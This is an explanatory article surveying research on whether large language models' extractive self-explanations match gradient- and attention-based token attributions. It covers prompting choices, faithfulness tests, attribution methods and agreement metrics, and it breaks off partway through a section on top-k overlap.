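# Do large language models' self-explanations agree with gradient- and attention-based token importance?

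## The two kinds of explanation being compared

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can label the tone of a film review and, when asked, list the words in the review that mattered for that label. Researchers call this list a self-explanation. They can also use the network's gradients and attention weights to compute how much each word contributed to the label. The two explanations may pick out different words, even though they concern the same model and the same label.

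Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) give an example from Llama 3-8B, an open-weight model made by Meta, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. The researchers showed the model two sentences from a film review and asked whether the sentiment was negative or positive. The first sentence mentions hints that the film "could be a blast", and the second reads "Alas, these are only hints." The model answered "Negative". When asked for the phrase that had most influenced this assessment, it returned the whole second sentence. This reply is an *extractive self-explanation*, meaning words or phrases of the input that a model names, when prompted, as the ones that decided its answer. Because an extractive explanation has to come from the input, it is much easier to check than a free-text explanation, which could contain anything, such as a remark that the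 reviewer sounds let down.

The computed explanation of the same answer gives every token a number, including "Alas", the comma after it, "these" and "blast". Each number is an *attribution*, which the survey *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) describes as the relevance of each input token to a prediction. The list of scores for one text is a saliency map. A saliency map ranks all the tokens, while Llama's reply only splits the snippet into five words that matter and thirteen that don't, without ranking the words in either group.

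A *token* is the unit of text a model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The model works by *next-token prediction*, computing each token from those before it, which Randl and colleagues write as $t_{n+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(t_0, \dots, t_n)$. To choose the next token, the network computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. An attribution usually explains one of these logits. For example, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a saliency map for the moment a model generates the word "Negative".

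In *zero-shot classification*, the prompt contains the text and the possible labels but no worked examples, as in the chat about the film. Both accounts of the answer are *local explanations*, meaning they concern one prediction on one text rather than how the model works in general.

### Ways of asking for the words

There is no standard way to ask for an extractive self-explanation, and the choices a researcher makes can change the words that come back.

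Researchers can ask the model for the label or the explanation first. Randl and colleagues asked for the label first and the phrase afterwards. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried both orders with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. Order matters because the model computes each token from everything before it. If the important words come first, they become part of the input that produces the label, but if they come second, the model has to justify a label it has already given.

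ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave no explanation, 88% when it gave the label and then scored every word, and 85% when it scored the words first. With only 100 sentences, the gap between the two orders is three sentences, which is weak evidence that the order matters. The drop from 92% seems more reliable because accuracy was lower with all four explanation prompts that the researchers tried.

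In one of their examples, a review praises a film for its portrait of a "conflicted soldier". On a scale from −1 (negative sentiment) to 1 (positive), ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 when it explained before classifying the review and 0.8 when it explained after classifying it as positive. The two prompts also differ in wording (only the second asks how important each word was to the classification), so order may not fully explain the difference. Huang and colleagues draw the stricter conclusion that a model under two different prompts is in effect two different models, and that one shouldn't compare their explanations directly.

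The number of words a model is asked to name can also affect how closely its choices match those of human annotators. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) left the number open in one condition and, in the other, asked for exactly as many words as annotators had marked in the same text. They measured the overlap with the annotators' words as an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that the annotators had marked with the share of the annotators' words that the model named. Before any fine-tuning, fixing the number raised this score in all fifteen combinations of five models and three datasets. The gain ranged from about 1 point out of 100 (GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of sentences) to 17 (Llama 2-7B on medical biographies).

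Part of that gain may come from the hint in the prompt, which reveals how many words are in the human answer. Randl and colleagues give the same hint when they ask for as many phrases as their annotators marked. Fixing the number lets researchers hide equally many words for every method they test. However, Fayyaz and colleagues warn that models may return the wrong number of words or words that do not occur in the text.

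A researcher can also ask for a score for each word instead of a list, which is closer in form to a saliency map, though the scores are coarse. The sentences in the ChatGPT experiment averaged 18.2 words, but the model used an average of only 2.72 distinct values per sentence when it explained first and 5.69 when it explained afterwards, mostly round ones such as 0.5 and 0.75. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model imitates how people would score the words. When they put finer-grained examples in the prompt, the values became less round, but ChatGPT tended to reuse an example's score when the same word appeared again.

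Lists and scores can also disagree. For a review of a film that takes the viewer "inside the rhythms of its subject", ChatGPT listed "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" as the top three words. When it scored every word of the same sentence, it gave "watch" 0.4, lower than "inside" (0.6), "film" (0.5) and "subject" (0.5).

The wording of the request also matters, though more subtly. Randl and colleagues asked what had influenced the assessment, while Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked for the words needed to determine the sentiment. These questions differ because a word can influence a label without being necessary for it. Madsen and colleagues also varied whether the prompt referred to the model's own judgement ("you"), a human's, or nobody's in particular, but this made little difference to their results for Llama 2-70B.

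(Names vary here too. Madsen and colleagues call the model's word list a "feature attribution" explanation, and *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it the "attribution" style, although in both cases the model writes the list and nobody computes a score from its internals.)

### Plausibility and faithfulness

People can also mark the words they consider evidence for a label, and the set of words they mark is called a *human rationale*. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, use two collections of human rationales for film reviews. In one, about eight people per sentence chose a label and then marked the words that supported it. Brandl and Eberle excluded anyone who chose the wrong label, averaged the remaining annotations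 and kept the words that scored above one half. In the other, two annotators per language received the correct label in advance and marked the words that supported it. Both kinds of rationale explain the label and carry no information about any model.

People don't always agree either. Brandl and Eberle had three annotators mark evidence for and against claims about climate change. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

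*Plausibility* is how closely an explanation matches human rationales. Fayyaz and colleagues call this human alignment. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines plausibility more loosely, as coherence with human reasoning. The narrower definition is easier to measure, because one can count the words an explanation shares with a human rationale.

In one sentence pair from the data that Fayyaz and colleagues used, the first sentence describes five children playing soccer and the second says that ten children are playing, so the correct label is "contradiction". The annotators marked "five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", matching one of the two annotated words. Llama 3-8B named "children" and "playing", the two words on which the sentences agree.

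*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. It is harder to measure, because nobody knows exactly how a network with billions of parameters produces its output, so there is no correct explanation to compare against. Researchers usually use a *masking test* instead, in which they hide the words that an explanation identifies as important and check whether the model's label changes. If the model depended on those words, hiding them should make the label more likely to change.

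The details differ between studies. Randl and colleagues mask a fifth of the tokens at a time, starting with the most important, and note when the label changes. Brandl and Eberle track the gap in probability between the right answer and the alternative, which can show that an answer has weakened even when the label doesn't change. Madsen and colleagues replace the named words with a marker for redacted text and let the model answer "unknown". They also run the check in a fresh chat, because a model that can see the earlier conversation may be responding to that.

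A plausible explanation can still fail this test. Madsen and colleagues gave Llama 2-70B a review that called a film about Ned Kelly awful and the worst the reviewer had seen in a long time. The model answered "Negative" and named "Awful" and "Worst" as the decisive words. Most readers would choose the same two. The researchers redacted both words and asked again in a new chat, and the model still answered "Negative". The result was the same for all three versions of the prompt, which differed in whose judgement they asked about, and for both redaction markers.

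The redacted review still complains that an Australian story looks as if it took place in America and that its hero has an Irish accent, and a human could probably guess the tone from that. A model might also guess the missing words, as Huang and colleagues point out about deletions in general. So the test shows that "awful" and "worst" were not necessary for the label, although the prompt had asked for words that were. The two words may still have influenced the first answer.

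Agarwal and colleagues offer a reason to expect explanations of this sort. Models learn from human writing, and developers then train them further on human ratings of their replies. Both stages reward explanations that sound right to people, and neither checks them against the computation behind the answer. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it explains why a sensible-looking list of words is weak evidence by itself. A model could produce the list from general knowledge of how people justify such labels.

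### Three questions that are easy to run together

Studies of self-explanations test whether the named words match human rationales, whether they match attributions, and whether either account matches the model's behaviour. An explanation can meet one of these criteria and fail another. In the Ned Kelly case, the named words match what a person would mark, but they fail the masking test. If a saliency map for the same answer put most of its weight on the complaint about the accent, it would disagree with the self-explanation, and masking that complaint as well might show that the map was the better guide. If the map instead put its weight on "awful" and "worst", it would agree with the self-explanation, but both would fail the masking test.

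Whether self-explanations match attributions matters in practice, mainly because self-explanations require less computation and less access to the model. Any model that answers questions can give a self-explanation, with one extra prompt or none if it explains itself along with the label. Gradients and attention weights require the model's own weights, which the makers of closed models do not release. Huang and colleagues could not compute gradients for ChatGPT, so they used methods that delete words and query the model again. One of these, LIME, needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes for each explanation. Randl and colleagues had to modify the models' code to compute their scores, which ruled out models available only through an online interface, and their hardware limited them to models of at most 8 billion parameters.

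If self-explanations and attributions agreed reliably on open models, someone using a closed model would have some reason to treat the words it names as an easy substitute for the attribution they cannot compute. But the substitute would be only as good as the attribution, which also has to pass the masking test.

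## How gradient and attention scores are computed

Let $f$ be the logit of the label the model gave, and let $e_1, \dots, e_T$ be the embeddings of the text's $T$ tokens. Attribution methods all estimate how much each token contributed to $f$, but they use different calculations and make different simplifications.

### Gradient saliency and gradient × input

The *gradient* of $f$ with respect to a token's embedding, written $\nabla_{e_t} f$, is a list of slopes. Each slope gives how fast $f$ rises as one number in the embedding rises. With the slopes for every token, one can estimate the effect of small changes $\delta_t$ to the embeddings:

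$$f(e_1+\delta_1, \dots, e_T+\delta_T) \approx f(e_1, \dots, e_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{e_t} f \cdot \delta_t$$

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the network as linear near the text. *Gradient saliency* scores each token by the size of its slopes, which reflects how much a small change to its embedding could change $f$. This sensitivity can be high even for a token that currently adds little to the logit.

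*Gradient × input* (GradIn) comes from the same formula. If we set one token's embedding to zero and leave the others unchanged, then $\delta_t = -e_t$, and the formula predicts that $f$ will drop by $\nabla_{e_t} f \cdot e_t$. This predicted drop is the token's score. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens, whereas occlusion removes tokens one at a time and reruns the model for each. The estimate can be poor because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and zeroing a whole embedding is a large change.

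Each token's gradient is a list of slopes, so the researcher also has to reduce it to one number. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) describes four common ways to do this: the mean of the slopes, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm), and their dot product with the token's embedding (gradient × input). For a token with slopes (2, −2) and embedding (0.5, 1), the mean is 0, the L1 norm is 4, the L2 norm is about 2.8, and the dot product is −1. The same token can therefore be scored as irrelevant, important, or evidence against the label, depending on the method.

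Randl and colleagues define GradIn as the element-wise product of gradient and embedding, but their formula doesn't specify how the entries are combined into a single score. In the review that Llama labelled "Negative", a signed map could give "Alas" a positive score and "blast" a negative one, while a norm would make both positive. This difference matters when the scores are compared with a self-explanation, which is a list of words without signs.

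They also run the approximation backwards, in a method of their own called *inverted gradient* (IGrad). GradIn estimates how far a change in the input would move the output. IGrad starts from a desired change in the output and estimates the change in the input that would produce it. With one input number and one output number, this is ordinary division: if the output rises by 2 for each unit of input, raising it by 1 takes half a unit. A real network has many numbers on both sides, so the slopes form a matrix $J$ (the Jacobian), and the researchers use its pseudo-inverse $J^{+}$, the nearest thing to dividing by a matrix:

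$$\Delta_{\text{input}} \approx J^{+} \, \Delta_{\text{output}}$$

IGrad is meant as a computed counterpart to the counterfactual explanation, in which someone edits a text until the label changes. When the input is a single number, a flatter slope means the input must change more to produce the same change in the output, so a high IGrad score doesn't mean the same thing as a high gradient.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

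Gradient-based scores can be low even for a word that determines the answer. Suppose a classifier computes a score $z$ and converts it into the probability of "Negative" with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the word "awful" alone raises $z$ from 0 to 6, the probability rises by almost 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.9975. But the slope of the function falls from 0.25 at $z = 0$ to about 0.0025 at $z = 6$, so gradient × input gives the word a score of only 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. This problem, called *saturation*, occurs because small changes in $z$ barely affect a probability that is already close to 1.

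*Integrated gradients* averages the slopes over a path instead of taking them at one point. The researcher picks a baseline $b$, such as embeddings of all zeros, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text, and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (e_t - b_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t} f\big(b + a(e-b)\big)\, da$$

In the example, the average slope between $z = 0$ and $z = 6$ is about 0.083, and 6 × 0.083 gives the missing half point. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

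Choosing a baseline is also a weakness of integrated gradients. A black image can serve as an empty input for an image model, but it is much harder to define an empty input for a language model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because the choice of baseline can greatly affect the explanation and, without a known correct explanation, researchers have no criterion for choosing one.

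Explaining the logit instead of the probability removes the flattening in the example, since the logistic function is applied after the logit is computed. Other parts of the network can still flatten out. Randl and colleagues argue that natural language is too ambiguous for a general-purpose model to saturate fully, and they report gradient sizes in support. For Llama 3-8B, the lowest and highest gradients per text averaged −1.05 and 1.04 on food recall notices and −0.64 and 0.58 on film reviews. For Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, these averages were all within 0.03 of zero. Some of Llama's slopes are therefore far from zero, but those of the decisive words may not be. The size of a gradient also depends on the scale of a model's embeddings, which makes the two models hard to compare.

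### Attention weights and AGrad

Attention offers another route from the output to the tokens. Llama, Gemma and most other current language models are *transformers*, networks that process a text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position draw information from other positions. The network computes three vectors at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of the current position with the key of every position $t$ that it can draw on, and converts the matches into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

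$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The step outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. The weights $\alpha_t$ are therefore the proportions in which the position mixes information from the others, so they can look like importance scores.

Each layer runs several attention computations, called *heads*, side by side, so there are many sets of weights to choose from. Gemma-7B has 28 layers with 16 heads each, or 448 weights for every pair of positions. The simplest attention map, usually called raw attention, averages the weights over the last layer's heads at the position where the model is about to write its label. Lopardo and colleagues note that taking the maximum over the heads instead can give a very different map. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weight matrices of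 all layers together to trace information back to the input.

Raw attention has a basic flaw as a measure of token importance, because a weight measures how much of a token's value the model takes, not how that value affects the answer. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values taken in full would add 0, 1 and 5 to the logit, they actually add 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the token with the lowest weight contributes the most.

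| Token | Attention weight | Effect of its value on the logit | Contribution (weight × effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Raw attention ranks the tokens A, B, C, but their contributions rank them C, B, A. The gradient supplies the missing column. If the logit is the sum of weight times effect, its slope with respect to each weight is exactly the effect: 0, 1 and 5. *AGrad* multiplies each attention weight by this slope and averages over the $H$ heads of the last layer $L$:

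$$\mathrm{AGrad}_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(L)}_{h,t}} \, A^{(L)}_{h,t}$$

In the example this gives 0, 0.3 and 0.5, the right order.

AGrad scores positions in the last layer, where each position holds information from other tokens as well as its own. The position of a full stop, for example, may hold a good deal of information about the sentence before it. Randl and colleagues accept this complication because transformers have *residual connections*, which add each layer's input to its output and so keep much of a token's own information at its position. They also cite the paper that introduced AGrad, which found that tracing the scores further back to the input did little to improve faithfulness.

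### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, a debate that Lopardo and colleagues recount. Jain and Wallace started it by proposing that attention weights should correlate with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither held in their experiments. They reasoned that if a model gives the same answer with quite different weights, the original weights can't be the reason for that answer.

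Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had swapped in new attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained network alone, which produced combinations that training would never have produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test would require training a whole model to reach the same predictions with different attention. They also rejected the demand for an exclusive explanation, since attention could be one of several. They partly agreed with Jain and Wallace on the first requirement. Others took positions in between. Serrano and Smith found attention a noisy predictor of a word's importance, and a 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the task, with attention doing better on questions of syntax.

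Lopardo and colleagues approach the question mathematically, with a transformer of one layer. For a single head, they show that the gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \, W_\ell (v_t - \bar{v}) \, W_k^\top q \right]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn embeddings into values and keys, $W_\ell$ turns the result of the attention step into the output, and $\bar{v}$ is the attention-weighted average of all values. The first term in the brackets covers the information the token carries. The second covers its pull on attention, and depends on whether its value does more for the output than the average value does. In the three-token example the average effect is 0.8, so shifting more attention to token A would lower the logit.

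The formula helps explain both camps' results. The weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, so gradients and attention should correlate to some extent. But the terms in brackets vary in size and sign, and attention weights don't include this information. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbation methods such as LIME give more insight than attention alone. Their proof covers one layer without the extra non-linear steps of real models, and they warn that it may not hold for deeper networks.

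Recent tests on large models give more mixed results. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares seven methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-70B by blanking out embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Raw attention from the last layer preserved the model's output best on average when high-scoring tokens were more likely to be kept (0.619, against 0.595 for gradient × input), and came second when they were more likely to be removed. In a separate test on smaller Llama and Mistral models, the researchers froze the attention weights at their original values so that attention could not shift when a word was removed. Several methods then consistently beat raw attention. Some words that receive a lot of attention apparently have little effect on the output, as in the worked example, though attention can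 still be a decent guide to which words matter to the output.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, one layer at a time, back to the tokens. It began as a way to score pixels in images, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads. Its central rule, conservation, is that the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit.

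At an ordinary layer, each input receives credit in proportion to what it put in. If input $i$ has activation $z_i$ and connects to unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the total that arrives at $j$, then (leaving out a small term for numerical stability)

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

A unit with relevance 1 that received 3 from one input and −1 from another, for a total of 2, passes back 1.5 and −0.5, which again sum to 1. In practice, the network's bias terms, the constants it adds at each layer, absorb some of the relevance.

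Attention doesn't fit this rule, because it multiplies weights and values that both depend on the text. Early versions for transformers treated the attention weights as constants and gave all the credit to the values. For token C in the example, the whole contribution of 0.5 would go to its value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) dropped this simplification. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method splits the credit for a product equally, so 0.25 goes to the value and 0.25 to the weight. The weight's share is then passed back to the queries and keys that set the weight. This requires going back through the softmax, the function that turns matches into weights. AttnLRP uses gradient × input for that step, which breaks strict conservation there.

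*AttnLRP* reports that its form of relevance propagation takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, and claims it is more faithful than earlier methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7b. Randl and colleagues nevertheless left relevance propagation out of their study that same year because they knew of no implementation that handled residual connections adequately, so their comparison covers only gradients and attention.

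Arras and colleagues point out a trade-off between the two families. LRP explains the logit's actual value but requires treating parts of the network as simpler than they are. Gradients need no such simplification, but they explain only how the logit would change, not its current value.

### Newer methods for text-generating models

Much of this work started with models that only classify text. *Decoder-only* models such as Llama generate text one token at a time, so an attribution has to explain each new token separately. Two recent methods are designed for this setting.

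In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose the Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS), which uses only attention weights. For each input token, MACS takes the strongest weight among the heads of each layer, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2, then multiplies the results from all layers together. Adding 0.2 prevents a zero weight in one layer from making the whole score zero. A token that gets steady attention across layers can score higher than one that gets strong attention in a single layer. With two layers, a token whose strongest weights are 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0 gets 0.92 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18.

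One test of MACS used Llama 3.1-8B and 350 questions whose answers appear word for word in an accompanying passage. The score measured how highly each method ranked the words of the answer, where 1 is a perfect ranking. MACS scored 0.601, AttnLRP 0.565 and attention rollout 0.147. MACS and AttnLRP performed about equally in tests that removed tokens. MACS slowed text generation by 23% and AttnLRP by 53%.

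The ranking test gives a map a higher score for highlighting the correct answer, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, and it counts only the best-scoring moment in each reply. MACS also ignores the effect of the values, so it would rank token A first in the worked example if A received the most attention in every layer. Lan and colleagues say that the meaning of "attention consistency" and its relation to other kinds of attribution still need careful interpretation.

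Grad-ELLM, which the 2026 faithfulness paper introduces alongside its tests, brings the values back in. For each layer, it multiplies a token's weight $\lambda_i$ by its value $v_i$ and by the gradient $w$ of the logit with respect to the result of the attention step:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_c w_c \, \lambda_i \, v_{ic}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the entries $c$ of the value vector. By the chain rule, the quantity inside the brackets is a weight times the slope with respect to that weight, as in AGrad. Grad-ELLM differs from AGrad by dropping negative scores, combining several layers, and replacing the attention weights with a flatter version, so that tokens whose weights the softmax pushed towards zero still get some credit.

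*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* reports that Grad-ELLM had the best average score for both Llama and Mistral in tests that tended to remove high-scoring tokens, though for one of the two models it led the next method by only 0.520 to 0.517. No method dominated in tests that tended to keep those tokens. Grad-ELLM is also fast, taking 0.32 seconds per film review with Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 0.63 for gradient × input and 6.45 for integrated gradients. The researchers chose the number of layers for each dataset and model based on performance on these same measures, which may inflate Grad-ELLM's scores.

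### Disagreement among the maps

It is not obvious which of these maps a self-explanation should be compared with. Lopardo and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to a sentiment model's prediction for one review. All seven gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative. Only the two attention maps ranked "popular" above every other word. One review is weak evidence, but Lopardo and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Neely and colleagues, which found little correlation among explanation methods, particularly in more complex settings.

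Faithfulness tests haven't established which map to prefer. New methods tend to score best in the papers that introduce them, as AttnLRP, MACS and Grad-ELLM each did on at least one measure. Some results are also close to chance. On Llama-3.1-70B, when higher-scoring tokens were more likely to be removed, random scores averaged 0.377, slightly better than gradient × input (0.372) and integrated gradients (0.366). In the same study, most methods beat random scores on the smaller models only at settings that affected more than half of the text. The researchers can't tell whether the maps rank the top words wrongly or the models need a lot of context.

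Many maps also favour tokens that people wouldn't name. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared integrated gradients with attention rollout on DistilBERT, a small model he had trained to classify film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Attention rollout often favoured punctuation, very common words and the marker at the start of the text. The study is small and Kancharla judged the maps by eye, so it can't show which method is more faithful. Randl and colleagues observe the same tendency in gradient and attention methods generally, and suggest that punctuation may matter for understanding the sentence even when it is irrelevant to the label.

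Instruction words can score highly for a similar reason. A model would be unlikely to answer "Negative" if the prompt did not ask for a label, so the logit depends on that instruction. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye et al., 2026) applied AttnLRP to prompts for writing code and found that the example code and the strategy instructions influenced the result most, even after excluding tokens that only mark the chat format. A self-explanation usually covers only the review, because that is what the prompt asks about. One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, such as those for "Negative" and "Positive", which should cancel much of the influence common to both. Arras and colleagues do this with two forms of a verb.

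A study that compares self-explanations with "the model's internals" is therefore comparing them with one or two particular maps, and the result depends on which maps it uses. Disagreement between two maps also limits how closely a self-explanation can match both. If two maps of the same text are uncorrelated, no self-explanation can correlate above about 0.71 with both. Even if the maps correlate at 0.5, the limit is about 0.87.

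## How agreement between two explanations is measured

Researchers have to put a self-explanation and an attribution in the same form before they can compare them. For example, a model might be given the made-up review "The plot drags and the jokes fail.", in which each word is one token and the full stop is the eighth. The model answers "Negative" and names "drags" and "fail" in its self-explanation. An attribution method gives the scores in the bottom row.

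| | The | plot | drags | and | the | jokes | fail | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

"Drags" is important in both explanations, but the attribution score for the full stop is twice that for "fail". Agreement between the two rows ranges from 0.33 to 0.69, depending on the measure.

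### From a phrase to a map

The 1s and 0s in the table follow a rule that Randl and colleagues use. They find the first occurrence of the phrase in the text, give its tokens a score of 1, and give all other tokens $10^{-9}$, which is effectively 0. Then they divide every map, including the computed ones, by its sum. Here "drags" and "fail" get 0.5 each.

The tiny number prevents division by zero when the phrase isn't in the text. But every token then gets the same score, which leaves the correlation with any other explanation undefined. Researchers still have to decide how to handle such replies.

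There can be many of them. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) prompted models to highlight matching passages in news interviews and reports extraction errors in up to 71% of cases. Some of these were passages that neither speaker had said in that form, while in others the model had highlighted only one of the two speakers. Smaller slips are easier to repair. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes changed capitals, extra spaces and cut-off words, and accepts a match if the similarity of two strings $s$ and $g$ is at least 0.9:

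$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(s, g)}{\max(|s|, |g|)}$$

Here Lev is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other. The rule accepts "only hint" for "only hints" (one edit in ten characters) but rejects "do not" for "don't", which scores 0.67. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) also uses approximate matching for most of its systems, but one rejects any text that doesn't match. Rejection is simple, but it leaves only the texts that the model copied accurately, and those may not be typical.

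Repeated words cause a different problem, because a text search can't determine which occurrence an explanation refers to. The review that Llama 3-8B labelled "Negative" begins with "Hints" and ends with "hints". If Llama's explanation had listed only "hints", a search that ignores capitals would have marked the start of the review, and a case-sensitive search would have marked the end.

Tokens don't always line up with words, and this can change the measured agreement. Suppose the tokeniser splits "drags" into "dr" and "ags", with attribution scores of 0.28 and 0.02. The self-explanation gives both pieces a 1, and Pearson's r, defined below, falls from 0.54 to 0.27, although the words the model named and the total attribution for "drags" are unchanged. Adding up the scores of each word's pieces before comparing avoids this but favours words with many pieces, while averaging them favours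 words with few.

Long phrases also make the importance map less precise. *What's Mine becomes Yours* notes that GPT-4 tended to highlight complete sub-sentences even when only part of them was relevant. Conversion then gives every word in the phrase equal weight, including the irrelevant ones.

### Correlation and cosine similarity

*Pearson's r* measures whether tokens that score above average in one map also score above average in the other. With $s_t$ for the self-explanation's score of token $t$, $a_t$ for the attribution's, and bars for averages,

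$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

In the example, this is $0.20 / \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.09} = 0.54$. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means no straight-line relation, and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

Because the self-explanation has only two values, r depends on just the average attribution of the named tokens (0.225), the average for the other tokens (about 0.092), the overall spread of the scores, and the share of tokens named. Swapping the scores of "drags" and "fail" would not change r, nor would adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number.

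A word list usually can't reach r = 1, even if the model names exactly the right tokens. Had the model named the two tokens with the highest scores, "drags" and the full stop, r would have been 0.95, the highest value that a list of any length can reach on this map. The attribution gives "fail" and "plot" different scores, but that list treats them the same. The highest possible r varies from text to text, so a moderate r may partly reflect the difference in format between a list and a set of scores.

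*Spearman's rank correlation* is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores, with tied tokens sharing the average of their ranks. In the attribution, the five lowest tokens share rank 3, "fail" has rank 6, and "drags" and the full stop share rank 7.5. In the self-explanation, the six unnamed tokens share rank 3.5 and the two named ones share rank 7.5. The correlation is 0.65. Multiplying the attribution scores of "drags" and the full stop by ten would not change it, because Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the scores.

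A common shortcut computes it from the difference $d_t$ between a token's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

This formula is exact only when there are no ties. For the example it gives 0.77 instead of 0.65, because almost all the values in a word list are tied. The difference is much less likely to matter for two computed maps, which rarely contain exact ties. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to compare such maps and finds Spearman's correlation a more reliable signal than cosine similarity.

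Researchers disagree about whether to compare ranks or scores. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) prefer Pearson's r, and they give a toy example in which two methods explain the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Both methods give "great" nearly all the weight, but they rank the other six words in opposite orders, with scores between 0.01 and 0.06. Pearson's r is 0.99. Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words the two methods put in the same order, is −0.43, and Spearman's correlation would be −0.25. Both rank correlations are negative because of tiny differences among unimportant words. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) mentions a similar criticism of Kendall's τ, that it's unrealistic to expect full rankings of tokens to match.

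Jukić and colleagues also found higher values for r than for τ when they compared attribution methods on two trained classifiers. I don't think much follows from this alone, since τ tends to be smaller than r on the same data. If two sets of scores are normally distributed, an r of 0.71 corresponds to a τ of about 0.50. The toy example also shows a weakness of Pearson's r, which can be high because of one large shared score even when the explanations disagree about all the other words.

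*Cosine similarity* leaves out the step of subtracting the averages:

$$\cos(s, a) = \frac{\sum_t s_t a_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t s_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}$$

The cosine similarity in the example is 0.69. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of either map, but it changes if a constant is added to a map's scores. Two maps without negative scores can't have a negative cosine, so unrelated maps can look fairly similar. If the model had named all eight tokens, which would not show which ones mattered, the cosine would have been 0.76, higher than for the sensible answer "drags" and "fail".

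### Overlap and Cohen's kappa

Another approach is to turn the attribution into a list instead of turning the list into scores. *Top-k overlap* takes the k highest-scoring tokens and counts how many of them the other explanation also selects. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, call the shared fraction *feature agreement*:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

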